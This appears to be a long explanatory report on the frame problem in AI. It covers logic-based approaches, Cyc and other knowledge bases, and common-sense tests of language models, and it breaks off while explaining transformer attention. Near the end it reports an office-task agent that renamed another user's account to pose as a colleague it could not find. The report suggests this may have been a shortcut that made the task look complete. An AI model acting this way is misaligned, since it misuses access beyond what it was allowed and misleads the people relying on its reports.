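# Language models and the frame problem: does learned world knowledge remove it or pass it on?

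## The frame problem and what a language-model agent is

In artificial intelligence (AI), the frame problem is the difficulty of keeping track of what an action does not change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. They wanted machines to use formal logic to deduce what the world would be like after they acted, but found that someone had to write down both what each action changes and, fact by fact, everything it leaves the same. Philosophers later borrowed the name for the wider puzzle of how any thinking being considers what matters in a situation without first going through everything that does not. Both puzzles bear on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. These programs appear to have much of the everyday knowledge that logicians struggled to write down, and people now use them to carry out tasks as well as to answer questions.

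### Painting an object and moving it

McCarthy and Hayes worked in the situation calculus, a logical notation in which the world passes from one situation to the next whenever somebody acts. A property that can differ between situations, such as the colour of a chair or the place where it stands, is a fluent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows the difficulty with just two actions and one effect axiom for each:

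- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose that object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anybody would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the two axioms imply only that A is in the garden. A conclusion follows deductively only if it holds in every world compatible with the premises. The axiom for moving specifies where the object ends up but not its colour, so the premises are compatible with a world in which moving A outdoors turns it red again.

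Two more axioms repair the gap:

- If x has a certain colour before someone moves it, x has the same colour afterwards.
- If x is at a certain position before someone paints it, x is at the same position afterwards.

These are frame axioms, and with them the expected conclusion follows, but a realistic description needs a great many. M actions and N properties make M times N pairs, and since most actions leave most properties unchanged, nearly every pair needs its own frame axiom. In a fairly modest domain with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes five properties, the designer must describe 500 effects and 99,500 non-effects. Even the toy example slightly understates the number of axioms needed. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) wrote four frame axioms for moving and painting, because the axioms must also state that moving one block leaves the other blocks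 in place and that painting one does not change the colour of the rest.

McCarthy and Hayes came to the problem through an example about a telephone call, which Schubert retells in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990). A caller plans to look up a number and dial it. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove from their axioms that the plan would work, because nothing guaranteed that the caller would still have a telephone after consulting the directory. They therefore added two assumptions, that looking up a number does not make the caller's possessions disappear and that it does not change where the other person is. Frame axioms like these are tedious to write, and some are also false. Schubert points out that the second is implausible in a world with several people, because the other person may go out while the caller is turning the pages.

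People manage without such lists. In an abstract for his 1987 paper, McCarthy noted that we are not conscious of large numbers of frame facts and do not mention them when we describe an action to someone else. Ordinary writing presumably contains very few frame axioms, though many of its descriptions assume them.

### The persistence default

People seem to rely on the rule of thumb that a fact stays true unless there is reason to think it has changed. Logicians call this the common sense law of inertia. A plainer name is the persistence default. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (Lifschitz, 1985) states it as "Generally, things remain as they were." If that sentence could be expressed in logic, it would replace the 99,500 axioms.

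Classical logic cannot express a default because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises can add conclusions but never remove one. A default conclusion has to be withdrawn if contrary information arrives. Suppose a logician writes an axiom that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. The old axiom still applies, so for an object moved into paint, the theory now proves both that it kept its colour and that it did not. The logician has to write the exception into the original axiom, then do the same for the next exception, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

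Nonmonotonic logics permit conclusions that later premises can defeat. Lifschitz illustrates one of them, circumscription, with six blocks, three on a table and three on the floor. Someone moves the fourth block from the floor to the table. The theory states that every block that is not "abnormal" is where it was before. Circumscription then restricts the interpretations to those in which as few blocks as possible are abnormal. The fourth block must be abnormal because it moved, but the other five need not be, so it follows that they are where they were before, without a separate axiom for each.

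Early versions of the approach gave wrong answers about some very simple stories, but logicians later found adequate solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the problem in this technical form as more or less solved. Schubert offered a solution within classical logic that lists, for each kind of change, every action that can cause it. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, objects that a similar proposal assumes someone knows all the possible causes.

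### Indirect effects and unlisted conditions

Two related problems arise once the persistence default is in place. One is the ramification problem, which is how to account for changes that follow from an action but are not part of its description. Imagine a robot that keeps a database of facts and takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea. It must correct the entry for the cup's location, while the entries for the teapot's location and the room's temperature can stay the same. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has left the cupboard too, and nobody can attach to "pick up the cup" a list of everything a cup might contain.

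The persistence default can lead to a wrong conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a suitcase with two locks, which is open exactly when both locks are open. One lock is already open, and somebody opens the other. No axiom lists "the suitcase opens" as an effect of turning that lock, so the default alone would imply that the suitcase stays closed. The theory must also include how the locks and the lid depend on each other, and that knowledge must override the default.

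The other related problem, which McCarthy called the qualification problem, is that no list of an action's preconditions, the things that must be true for it to work, is ever complete. His example in *Circumscription* was crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and one can go on adding requirements until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply. He also described someone who hears the standard solution to a river-crossing puzzle and objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Such objections are hard to refute, but a sensible solver ignores them. Nonmonotonic logic helps in part, because a designer can state "the boat will get you across" as a default and add exceptions later without rewriting it, but it leaves open which exceptions are worth checking before acting.

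### Three questions that share a name

By the 1980s, people were using "frame problem" to mean at least three different things. The technical frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes posed, is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without writing an axiom for every non-effect.

How much of its database a machine must check after each action is a separate question. A robot with a huge database that checked every entry each time it moved its arm would probably never finish making the tea. The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the usual remedy the "sleeping dog" strategy: change only the entries that the action is known to affect and leave the rest alone. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, used this strategy. According to McCarthy, this convenience limited STRIPS to expressing facts about a single situation, so it could not compare one situation with another. The strategy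 also fails when the list of things an action affects is incomplete. If the list includes the cup and the cupboard but omits a spoon that moved with the cup, the robot's database will still place the spoon in the cupboard.

McDermott suspected that logic would always be slow at this kind of bookkeeping. McCarthy disagreed and gave a counterexample in his 1987 draft. Suppose a robot has carried out 1,000 actions and needs to know whether a certain block is still red. It could check all 1,000 actions one by one. But if every action moved blocks, and the robot can use the general fact that moving blocks affects only their locations, it can answer in a single step. This works because the actions fall into natural classes. McCarthy conceded that if it were random which actions affected which properties, the machine might have to trace the whole sequence, and so would a person.

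The relevance problem is wider than either of these. It is the problem of how a reasoner finds what matters to a situation without examining everything it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced it in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. One of them, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but fails to infer that the bomb will come out with it.

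The designers build a successor, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, then starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The bomb explodes before it finishes. So the designers build R2D1, which sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing visible. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant. It is still adding to the list when the bomb goes off.

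R1 ignored the bomb when it needed to consider it. R1D1 made correct deductions but ran out of time. R2D1 tried to ignore irrelevant implications, which seemed sensible, but it had to examine each one to find out whether it was irrelevant. Dennett thinks a robot needs a design that ignores most of what it knows and works with a well-chosen part, without needing a complete search to choose that part.

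Dennett argues that better information would not have saved these robots. He imagines R1D1 with the correct probability for every effect of pulling the wagon, including 0.7864 that the wheels make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb stays on board. The robot would still have to find the figure for the bomb among all the others before the bomb went off. He concludes that the frame problem is different from the problem of learning what the world is like, and would remain even if that problem were completely solved. This is probably the argument that matters most for language models, since they have clearly learned a great deal.

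Relevance also depends on the task. Taking the cup out matters for a robot making tea because the robot can now fill it, and for a robot cleaning the cupboard because the patch of shelf where the cup stood is now bare. Philosophers have drawn pessimistic conclusions from this. Hubert Dreyfus argued that recognising the right context leads to a regress of further contexts, and Jerry Fodor argued that anything a reasoner knows might turn out to be relevant.

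McCarthy did not like this use of his term. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow question, which he thought nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved, and finding another name for the general one. The entry on logic-based AI supports him, arguing that the broad reading loses touch with the real logical problems that researchers discovered. Dennett suggested that if solving the narrow problem only moves a deeper difficulty elsewhere, the deeper difficulty has the better claim to the name. Both positions are reasonable, and giving the two problems separate names settles most of the disagreement, but it doesn't address Dennett's suspicion that a solution may only have moved the difficulty.

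### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and produces a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly choosing one of these and adding it to the text so far.

The weights get most of their content from pretraining, in which developers feed the network a very large body of text from web pages, books and computer code. At each point the network predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable. In one story, for example, someone might paint a chair blue, carry it into the garden and later sit down on "the blue chair". To predict the word "blue" well, the network needs something that works like a frame axiom, although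 no programmer wrote one. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and use software tools.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it has stored in its weights. This knowledge is broad, and for most models in use it stops changing when training ends. The weights may contain a great deal about how configuration files generally work, but they will contain nothing about a file that somebody created this morning. That information has to reach the model through its context window, the text it can use when producing its next output. The window is limited in size and holds the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents that someone has supplied. Information that is in neither the weights nor the window cannot influence the output.

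In this report, an agent is a language model run in a loop. A program places the task and a description of the available tools in the context window. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The program carries out the request and appends the result to the window, and the model writes its next request from the updated window. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

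The tea-making robot kept its picture of the world in a database, where a designer could inspect the entry for the spoon. A basic language-model agent has no such database. Its belief state, or current estimate of its environment, is implicit in its weights and the text in its context window. It perceives nothing between tool calls, so if it opened a file twenty steps ago, it has the contents as they were then.

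### Renaming a configuration file

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a configuration file in a software project from "settings.yaml" to "service.yaml". A configuration file contains values that a program reads when it starts, such as a database address. The project has several thousand files, and several people work on them. The agent can rename the file with one command.

That command doesn't change the contents of the file. The database address stays the same, and so does the text of every other file in the project. A logic-based planner would need frame axioms or a persistence default to conclude this. The agent will normally act as if it were true without reopening the file to check, and it will be right.

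But the project also has a start-up script that looks for "settings.yaml". Once the file is renamed, the script can't find it and the program does not start. This is an indirect effect, like the spoon moving with the cup, except that it happens because renaming the file left the old name in the script unchanged. The renaming command reports no error, since it renamed the file as intended.

The request also depends on the project not already containing a file called "service.yaml". If it does, the usual renaming command on many systems overwrites that file without warning. The developer did not mention this precondition and very likely never thought of it. As with the rowboat, it is easy to add others, such as that the agent has permission to change the folder and that no colleague is halfway through editing the same file.

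Before it acts, the agent has to decide which of the several thousand files to read. If it reads none, it is in R1's position, while if it tries to read them all, it is closer to R1D1's, and the files may not fit in the context window. A text search for the old name will find the start-up script. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem illustrates the limit of search tools with a web search engine, which can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", though it remains a mystery how a reasoner would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant in the first place. In the software project, one script might build the file name by joining "settings" to ".yaml" while it runs. The full name appears nowhere in that script, so a search for it will miss the script.

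## Where background knowledge comes from: hand-built knowledge bases and pretraining

An experienced programmer might still find the script that a search for "settings.yaml" misses, because programmers know that scripts sometimes build file names out of parts and would search for "settings" as well. Nobody explains this when asking a colleague to rename a file. It is background knowledge, the everyday facts that people take for granted when they speak or give instructions. The two main ways to give a machine such knowledge are to write the facts down in a formal language and to have a network learn them from ordinary text during pretraining.

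### Facts too obvious to print

The largest attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started in 1984. In *Evaluating CYC*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2016) describes the original plan, which was to encode the contents of 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. The team expected this to take ten years.

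Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of the facts his team had to write by hand. People must be awake to eat. You can usually see someone's nose but not their heart. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even children's books are unlikely to state such facts, and Lenat thought that telling someone these facts would probably confuse or insult them.

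Lenat chose to write about a million axioms by hand because he saw no other way to start. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. A program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are, so it needs some common sense before it can learn more by reading. Lenat hoped that from the mid-1990s his program would know enough to help collect the rest.

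*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found their facts. They read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. One example was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". "Its" refers to the horse, but would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof", so the reader must know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. A staff member would generalise this knowledge as far as it stayed true by default, for instance to "animals have heads". They would then add related facts, such as that a horse keeps the same head for its whole life, which is the kind of fact that frame axioms state.

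Each fact goes into the database as an assertion in a logical language called CycL. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, print a selection, including these:

- (genls CombustionReaction ChemicalReaction): every combustion reaction is a chemical reaction.
- (arg2Isa biologicalMother FemaleAnimal): a biological mother is a female animal.
- (genlPreds catalyst unchangedActors): the catalyst in a chemical reaction is one of the things that the reaction leaves unchanged.

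The assertion about catalysts records a non-effect, and it covers every reaction that has a catalyst. Cyc's builders relied heavily on general statements like this to replace many specific ones. For example, they wanted Cyc to include the fact that no moose is a mouse. Ten thousand kinds of living thing make about 100 million pairs, too many to enter one by one, so they gave Cyc the biologists' classification of species and a single rule to assume that two groups share no members unless one is a subgroup of the other. The persistence default replaces a long list of frame axioms in much the same way.

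### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus work through an example of how Cyc uses its assertions. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description does not mention a smile, but six axioms connect the two:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
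- Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

To prove that the person is smiling, the program first assumes that the person is not. It then combines statements two at a time. The first two axioms imply that people love their daughters, and together with the description, this implies that this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, the program derives a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling. The steps also serve as the explanation.

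This is an argument rather than a proof, because each axiom is true only by default. Cyc often finds arguments on both sides and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose, to use Lenat and Marcus's example, that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, and that most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc chooses the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. The team first attached a numerical certainty to each assertion but later dropped the numbers for most of them. Lenat explained that nobody really knows whether the certainty of seeing someone's nose but not their heart is 0.99982, and that the scheme becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

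Searching for a chain of axioms is slow when there are millions to choose from. By 2023 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each fast on one type of problem. One stored chains of locations in advance, so it could find in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a fallback, but the team quietly turned it off after Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time. When Cyc was too slow at a new application, the team asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often built another specialised program from the answer. So people had to supply both the facts and many of the shortcuts for using them.

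### Microtheories

Cyc also saves time by dividing its knowledge into microtheories, bundles of assertions that hold in one context. The fact about noses and hearts assumes sighted people and enough light. A microtheory for total darkness can contain the assertion that you cannot see anything, and the two do not conflict because they belong to different contexts. Similarly, Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and answer that there are none in the real world.

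Contexts can inherit from one another. The context for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for hockey, professional sports and Canadian sports, so nobody has to enter the rules of hockey twice. Assertions can also leave out whatever their context assumes, so those in a context for 2023 don't need to begin with "in the year 2023". Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995 and about 10,000 named ones by 2023.

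Unlike Dennett's R2D1, a program that works within a microtheory can ignore irrelevant assertions without examining each one. But people decided what went into each microtheory, and a program facing a new situation still has to work out which one to use. This is part of what Dreyfus meant when he replied that storing facts was never the hard part. Davis similarly argues that having enough rules is only part of what Cyc needs, and that avoiding distraction by the wrong ones is probably harder. He asked the team to publish examples that Cyc could handle, with variants that would help explain why it did not pursue the wrong line of reasoning, but very few had appeared by 2016.

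### What Cyc achieved

In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc held about a million axioms and had taken a person-century of work. In 2006 Matuszek and colleagues reported 2.2 million assertions and about 900 person-years of work. By 2023 the database held tens of millions of assertions, and the team had spent four decades and 2,000 person-years on it. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Tsai (2025) quotes an estimate of 30 million assertions at a cost of $200 million.

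This work had some practical results. For a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical correlations, many of them spurious, between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases. Cyc searched for chains of biological reasoning that could explain each correlation. One chain that ended in early-onset osteoporosis also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check in the patients' records. Other systems have also used Cyc's concepts. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, notes that a knowledge base at Northwestern University incorporates those in OpenCyc, a free portion of Cyc.

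Even so, Davis found that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure, and that few people outside the project used it. But he also noted that customers had kept paying for 30 years and were presumably satisfied, though outsiders could not tell what they were using it for. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's approach may have failed to spread because the system was closed. Cyc more clearly fell short of Lenat's own standard. He had expected hand-written knowledge to start automatic learning in the mid-1990s, yet nearly thirty years later he and Marcus were still describing a database in which people wrote and checked each axiom.

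### From collected facts to generated ones

Other projects used simpler formats and many more contributors. ConceptNet links everyday ideas with a fixed set of relations, so one entry might record that eating includes swallowing. Much of its content came from volunteers who typed simple sentences into a website. ATOMIC concentrates on events and people, and each entry links an event to a result through a relation. For example, one entry uses the relation "effect" to record that someone who plays a football game feels tired, and another records that a tired person wants to rest. These entries are easier to write than CycL, but they cannot express much of what CycL can, such as a rule with several conditions or a belief about someone else's belief.

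A database of this kind has no answer for an event that nobody entered. In 2019 Antoine Bosselut and colleagues addressed this with COMET, a language model further trained on entries from ATOMIC and ConceptNet. Given an event and a relation, COMET generates the missing result, even for an event not in the database. Human judges accepted up to 77.5% of its first-choice answers in the style of ATOMIC and 91.7% in the style of ConceptNet. The model had already been trained on a large body of text, and the further training taught it to express what it had learned in the format of the databases.

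In 2021, Peter West and colleagues replaced the human writers almost entirely with GPT-3, a large language model. In a method they called symbolic knowledge distillation, they showed it a few ATOMIC entries and asked for more. It produced about 6.5 million, roughly ten times as many as the comparable part of the human-written version. Judges accepted 78.5% of these, against 86.8% of the human ones. The researchers then trained a second model on human judgements to filter out bad entries. The strictest filter kept about 2.5 million, of which judges accepted 96.4%. The filtered collection was therefore both larger and more accurate than the human one, although people still had to supply the examples and the judgements. Lenat had expected hand-written facts to make machine learning possible, whereas here a model that had already learned from text wrote the facts.

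### What writers leave out

This success is puzzling at first, because people rarely write what everyone knows. Lenat and Marcus searched the web for whether people believe that cats can breathe, and found tens of millions of pages on related questions but none on that one. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the general problem that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who drew attention to it in 2013, found that "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed" in a very large collection of text.

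Writers leave frame knowledge, or knowledge of what an action doesn't change, unstated more often than most other knowledge. A travel writer may report that her suitcase fell off the luggage rack, but not that it stayed the same colour when she boarded the train. A program that learned only from what sentences state outright would pick up far more about exceptions than about what normally stays the same.

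But the facts writers leave out still affect the words they choose. A veterinary page about a cat with breathing difficulties does not state that cats breathe, but it would make no sense if they didn't. Cyc's staff looked for facts that writers omit but readers need, and pretraining makes use of the same omissions on a much larger scale. As with the blue chair in the garden, a network will better predict the words after "the horse was led into the barn while its" if its weights somehow reflect that horses have heads and barns have roofs. Better prediction does not by itself show whether the network has learned this as a general default or as a pattern that holds only for familiar sentences.

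Some kinds of background knowledge appear in text more often than others. In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT questions from 11 common-sense tests. It scored 94% on one set of school science questions but only 62% on questions about social situations and 52% on questions about time. They suggest this is because textbooks often explain science, while few texts mention, for example, that students dislike big exams. This is plausible, but other things also affected the scores. ChatGPT responded to 13 of the 100 social questions that it had too little information to answer, and the researchers marked these as wrong. People also find the questions about time hard, scoring 75.8%.

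### Having the facts and knowing which ones matter

Early tests gave the sceptics good reason for doubt. In 2021 Xiang Lorraine Li and colleagues checked how much of a model's score could come from surface cues, for example by showing it the possible answers without the question. They concluded that pretrained models fell well short of people unless they were trained for the specific test, and that neither making the models larger nor giving them a few examples closed the gap. That conclusion is now out of date. In 2023 ChatGPT scored 67% in Bian and colleagues' sample from HellaSwag, a test that asks how an everyday scene continues. OpenAI, using a different procedure, reported 95.3% for GPT-4 on that test the same year, about the same as people.

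Bian and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could identify the knowledge needed to answer a question, which matters more here. They took 20 questions from each test and asked it to list the necessary facts. One question was whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag. ChatGPT listed five items, including how to tie a rubber band. The human judges found only two useful and added two missing facts: that a can is hard while a bag is soft, and that people prefer soft pillows.

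The researchers scored each list on the share of its items that were necessary and the share of necessary items that it included. The combined scores averaged between 47 and 76 out of 100, depending on the test. The lists lost points mostly for including unnecessary items. On the HellaSwag questions, they covered 84% of what the judges thought necessary, but only 56% of their items were necessary. Listing too much resembles R2D1's difficulty more than R1's. But the lists are limited evidence, because a list that a model writes on request may not show what it used to choose its answer. Similarly, people who choose the trash bag at once might not think to mention that cans are hard.

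Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by testing each fact separately. They built about 39,000 sets of multiple-choice questions from ATOMIC and gave them to seven models. Some questions ask for one fact, such as the effect of playing a football game. Others combine two or three. For example, playing football makes people tired, and tired people want to rest, so what does someone want to do after playing football? The model also answers a separate question about each fact involved, which shows whether it knows the facts behind its answer to the combined question.

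| What the researchers measured | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts answered correctly | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| Combined questions answered correctly | 65.2% | 87.8% |
| Correct combined answers where all the single facts were also correct | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Combined questions answered correctly when all the single facts were correct | 75.1% | 93.5% |

GPT-4o was the strongest of the seven models. The 49.7% figure suggests that half of its correct answers rested on incomplete knowledge, and simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a model knows four facts in five and its gaps fall at random, it will know both of two facts 64% of the time and all of three facts 51% of the time. GPT-4o's results were 55% to 63% for two-fact questions and 38% to 43% for three-fact questions, somewhat worse than random gaps alone would predict. Some answers can also be reached in more than one way.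 Li and colleagues found such cases when they checked errors by hand, but considered them rare.

In the last row of the table, GPT-4o had every fact it needed and still got a quarter of the combined questions wrong. Prompting it to recall the relevant knowledge before answering raised its accuracy from 75.1% to 80.4%, so part of the problem was applying the facts. Some of the remaining errors may come from the questions, which were generated by a program and can be hard to follow. One of the researchers tried 100 of them and scored 87%. By late 2026, GPT-4o was well behind the best models, so these percentages describe an earlier generation of models.

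### Mistakes, exceptions and updates

Hand-written assertions and trained weights tend to go wrong in different ways. Davis assumed that nearly everything in Cyc was true, because people had written it carefully. But he could not estimate how much it left out, since nobody has a representative sample of common sense to compare it with. Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough. Language models can respond on almost any topic, including many that no Cyc employee considered, but nobody has checked their content fact by fact. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for a source, for example, it cited a nonexistent article and attributed it to real authors and a real journal.

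Exceptions are explicit in a hand-built system. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) describe a simple case in which birds inherit the ability to fly and the entry for penguins cancels it. Cyc can add exceptions to exceptions. For example, teachers typically sit for much of the day, gym teachers do not, and a particular gym teacher might while recovering from an injury. But someone has to think of each exception. A language model's training text may include thousands of exceptions that no designer would have listed, but the model has no entry that someone could check to see whether it will apply the right one.

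Neither method guarantees consistency. Lenat and Marcus report that ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. When someone adds an assertion to Cyc that appears to contradict an existing one, a tool flags the conflict, and that person can assign the two assertions to different contexts. Cyc still contains contradictions, which Matuszek and colleagues acknowledge are difficult to avoid in a very large, mostly hand-made database. But someone who finds one can see which assertions are responsible, because Cyc can list every fact and rule behind an answer and where each came from. A language model can also write an explanation, but it may not match how the model reached its answer.

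Cyc and language models differ most clearly in how they are updated. To record that Sweden has a new king, a Cyc employee adds one dated assertion, and later conclusions can draw on it. A language model's weights have no single entry for the king. Its developers can retrain it, which may change other answers, or someone can put the new fact in the context window and rely on the model to give it priority. Neither system has information about a configuration file that somebody created this morning until someone or something supplies it.

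### The case for using both

In Lenat's last paper, published on 31 July 2023, he and Marcus argued that trustworthy AI would need to combine the two approaches. They proposed that Cyc could look for arguments against a language model's claims and reject some of the false ones. Cyc could also generate millions or billions of statements too obvious for anyone to write, such as "cats can breathe", and developers could train future models on them to make up for reporting bias.

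Language models could also help Cyc by translating ordinary sentences into CycL. The Cyc team tried this with GPT-3, using a sentence that asked whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked impressive at first, but it had the date, not the person, touching the object. The team thought even this might save some work, because Cyc could start from the faulty translation and correct it.

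The paper proposes a combined system but does not test one. Checking a fluent but unreliable program with a slower, stricter one is a sound idea if the stricter one covers the topic. The case for using Cyc to write obvious statements is weaker, because West and colleagues had already obtained millions of everyday facts from a language model and filtered out most of the bad ones with a second model, with a tiny fraction of the labour that went into Cyc.

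Marcus continued to doubt that common sense would emerge from training on text. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Davis and Marcus acknowledge that newer models no longer made the specific mistakes they had found in GPT-3, but they report others. In Davis's tests, a version of GPT-4o answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth, and confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. Davis and Marcus argue that developers can fix any one example, but that new examples keep appearing because nobody has found a robust solution.

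Davis and Marcus also cite a test of agents on 175 office tasks, in which the best model completed 24%. One agent could not find a colleague it needed to contact on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. It is ordinary frame knowledge that renaming an account does not change who reads its messages. They conclude that the model did not understand the difference between the software and the real world. But the model may have known the difference and taken a shortcut that made the task look complete. More background knowledge would help only if the first explanation is correct.

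Davis and Marcus predicted that agents would not work well until researchers made major progress on common sense, which they thought might require "wholesale revisions" in how people approach AI. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The models that ran them were still networks trained on text and other data, without a hand-built store of common sense like Cyc. This is strong evidence that learned knowledge can support useful work, but weaker evidence that agents are reliable, because an agent can complete most of its tasks and still miss an obvious fact in the next one.

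## How a trained network can hold frame knowledge without frame axioms

Nobody can find a statement in a language model's weights that moving a chair leaves its colour unchanged. Yet models usually answer as if they contained one, even for objects and actions that no designer listed. The strongest technical case that pretraining removes the frame problem starts from how they do this. It covers both the technical frame problem and the question of how much a machine must check after each action. The case is good for single actions and short stories, but weaker when a model has to follow a long series of changes.

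### Prediction as default reasoning

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

Suppose a story says that Ana painted her red chair blue and carried it into the garden, where a neighbour asked what colour it was. Writers who describe someone carrying a chair nearly always treat its colour as unchanged, so training makes "blue" a far more probable answer than any other colour. In a second version of the story, Ana also lowers the chair into a large pot of white paint on the way. A third version adds that the paint had dried solid years ago. The numbers below are invented, but a capable model would behave roughly like this.

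| What the story says | Blue | White | Red | Other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana paints the chair blue and carries it into the garden | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| On the way, she lowers it into a pot of white paint | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The paint in the pot had dried solid years ago | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the model's answer matches the persistence default. In the second, the model withdraws that conclusion, which classical logic does not allow because it is monotonic. The model can do so because the probability of "blue" given the whole story can be higher or lower than its probability given the first sentence. The third row is an exception to an exception. A Cyc employee would have had to think of it and enter it, but here it is just another sentence in the text.

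The arithmetic also leaves every conclusion open to revision. No later evidence could lower a probability of exactly 1, but the function that produces a model's output probabilities never gives exactly 1 or 0, so even a near-certain answer can change when the text changes.

An exception can cancel a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of default reasoning for language models, uses the rule that heavy blocks are normally on the table. A reasoner told that block A is heavy should conclude that it is on the table. The test may then add that block A is not on the table, or only that it is an exception to the rule. The second statement removes the reason to think the block is on the table but gives no new location. A good predictor should then spread its probability over several places, as it would for a block it knew nothing about. Ana's pot of white paint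 is an easier case because the exception also supplies the new colour.

This approach needs no axiom for each pair of action and property, because all the pairs share the same weights. When the training software adjusts the weights to predict a story about carrying a chair, it also changes what the network predicts about carrying a lamp, to the extent that the network represents the two in similar ways. The model computes a probability for whether the chair kept its four legs, its weight or its owner only when the text reaches a point where that affects the next word. Dennett's R1D1 instead worked out the consequences of its action in advance, whether or not they were relevant, and was still proving things about the wagon's wheels when the bomb went off.

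But the probabilities describe text. Writers mention a colour more readily when it has changed, and in a detective story an author may describe the chair precisely because somebody has repainted it. In plain descriptions and instructions, what a writer would probably put next usually agrees with what is probably true. Developers also train models further to give true answers, but the probable text can still differ from the truth.

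### How attention works

To answer "blue", a network has to connect the neighbour's question with a word several sentences earlier. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, explains why earlier methods found this hard. One method gave each word a fixed list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. A fixed vector for "it" cannot show that "it" means the chair in this story. Recurrent networks added context by reading one word at a time and passing a summary forward, but they tended to lose connections between words that were far apart. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Its central mechanism is attention.

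The network starts with one vector for each token. From each vector it computes three more, using weights that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what a token's position needs from the rest of the text, the key represents what a token has to offer, and the value is the information that the network passes on. Stacking these vectors, one row for each token, gives three tables called Q, K and V. The attention formula is:

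softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network evaluates it in four steps:

- QKᵀ compares every query with every key. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, which gives one score for each pair of tokens.
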